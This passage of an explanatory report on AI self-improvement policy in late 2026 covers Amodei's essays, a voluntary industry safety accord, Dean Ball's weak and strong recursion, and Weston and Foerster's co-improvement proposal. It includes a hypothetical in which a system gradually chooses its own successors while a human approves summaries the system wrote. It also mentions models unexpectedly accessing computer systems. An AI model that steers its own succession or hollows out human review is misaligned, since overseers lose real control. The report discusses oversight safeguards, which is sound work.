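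The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that risk assessments and audits would have much effect, because a company determined to do the minimum could write a report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The ban would need a way to tell when a system had become too capable. The four-model system might become that capable through a series of small merges, so its developer would have to test it often enough to notice.

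Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident about safety, or say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

Other countries may also gain less from an American slowdown than feared. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate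 it. These estimates are rough, and the lead could shrink more if Chinese developers found advances of their own.

#### The position in December 2026

The US government has refused to slow AI development. Parekh writes that it called Amodei's September plan a hoax, and the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. It relies mainly on the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September.

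CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the companies' 3 December agreement. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for controls that stop models from unexpectedly accessing computer systems. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due, and each company aims to have an independent board committee to review its compliance. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may improve its models or how often a system may replace its own models. Good internal controls could catch a risky merge if they applied to models used only inside the company.

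Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. At the start of December, the heads of two leading companies supported some kind of limit, but no US law limited the pace of development. Anthropic's 14-day wait was voluntary, so the company could end it.

### Human control without a speed limit

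Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional, argues that proposals to slow self-improvement often target the wrong thing. Writing before Amodei's second essay, he distinguished two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its own successor. Ball thinks weak recursion is normal but strong recursion has never happened.

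He accepts METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no sign of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually wrote the specifications. However, Infobae reports signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

Ball thinks a ban on using AI to improve AI would do too much harm. It would hold back medicine and materials research, and it could make AI less safe, because every leading company relies on AI models to monitor other models, strengthen its computer security and study alignment. It would also disrupt ordinary work. An OpenAI chart that Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Ball still thinks weak recursion could make the most advanced systems considerably riskier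 within about a year, and he wants laws to ensure that people keep practical control over how AI companies develop new models.

He and Amodei disagree less than it first appears, because Amodei also distinguishes AI assistance from full self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people. Amodei proposes a temporary restriction on assistance from the newest models. Their disagreement depends on whether weak recursion could turn into strong recursion before anyone noticed. A rule about human control may be enough if people would notice the change in time, but if they might not, the temporary restriction gives them time to look for it.

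In the four-model system, that change could happen gradually. At first an engineer chooses each merge. Later the system chooses and the engineer studies the results. Eventually the engineer just reads a summary that the system wrote and approves two versions a week. A person signs off at every stage, but by the last stage the system is in practice choosing its own successors.

Ball insists that human control has to be real, so someone has to check whether it is. A company could occasionally submit a version with a known fault, such as the risky merge, to see whether the reviewer rejected it. If the reviewer approved it, the company would know that the reviewer's signature was no longer good evidence of a careful review.

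### Improving AI together with people

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose designing AI so that people stay involved. Their goal is "co-improvement", in which AI and human researchers make each other better at research. Developers would create tests of how well a model collaborates and train models to do better on them, much as they now do for programming. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse failures together.

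In the four-model example, a chemist and the system might review the failed schedules together. The system could suggest merging the planning and laboratory models, list what the merge might damage, and offer a safer alternative, such as giving the planning model a table of drying times. The chemist would get better schedules and understand the problem better. The risky merge would be less likely to go ahead, provided someone thought to ask about dangerous requests.

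Weston and Foerster think this would be faster as well as safer than leaving AI to improve itself. They point out that major advances in AI have usually combined new data with new methods, and that researchers went down many dead ends to find them. People and AI currently have different strengths, so together they might find the next advance sooner. Involving people at each step would also give them more chances to correct the direction. Their position paper includes no experiment comparing the two approaches, so the claim about speed is untested.

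The claim may also hold only for a while. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and successful co-improvement to eventually produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. As people's contributions became less useful, including them would start to slow the work down. A company in close competition would then need some other reason to keep people involved, such as a legal requirement.
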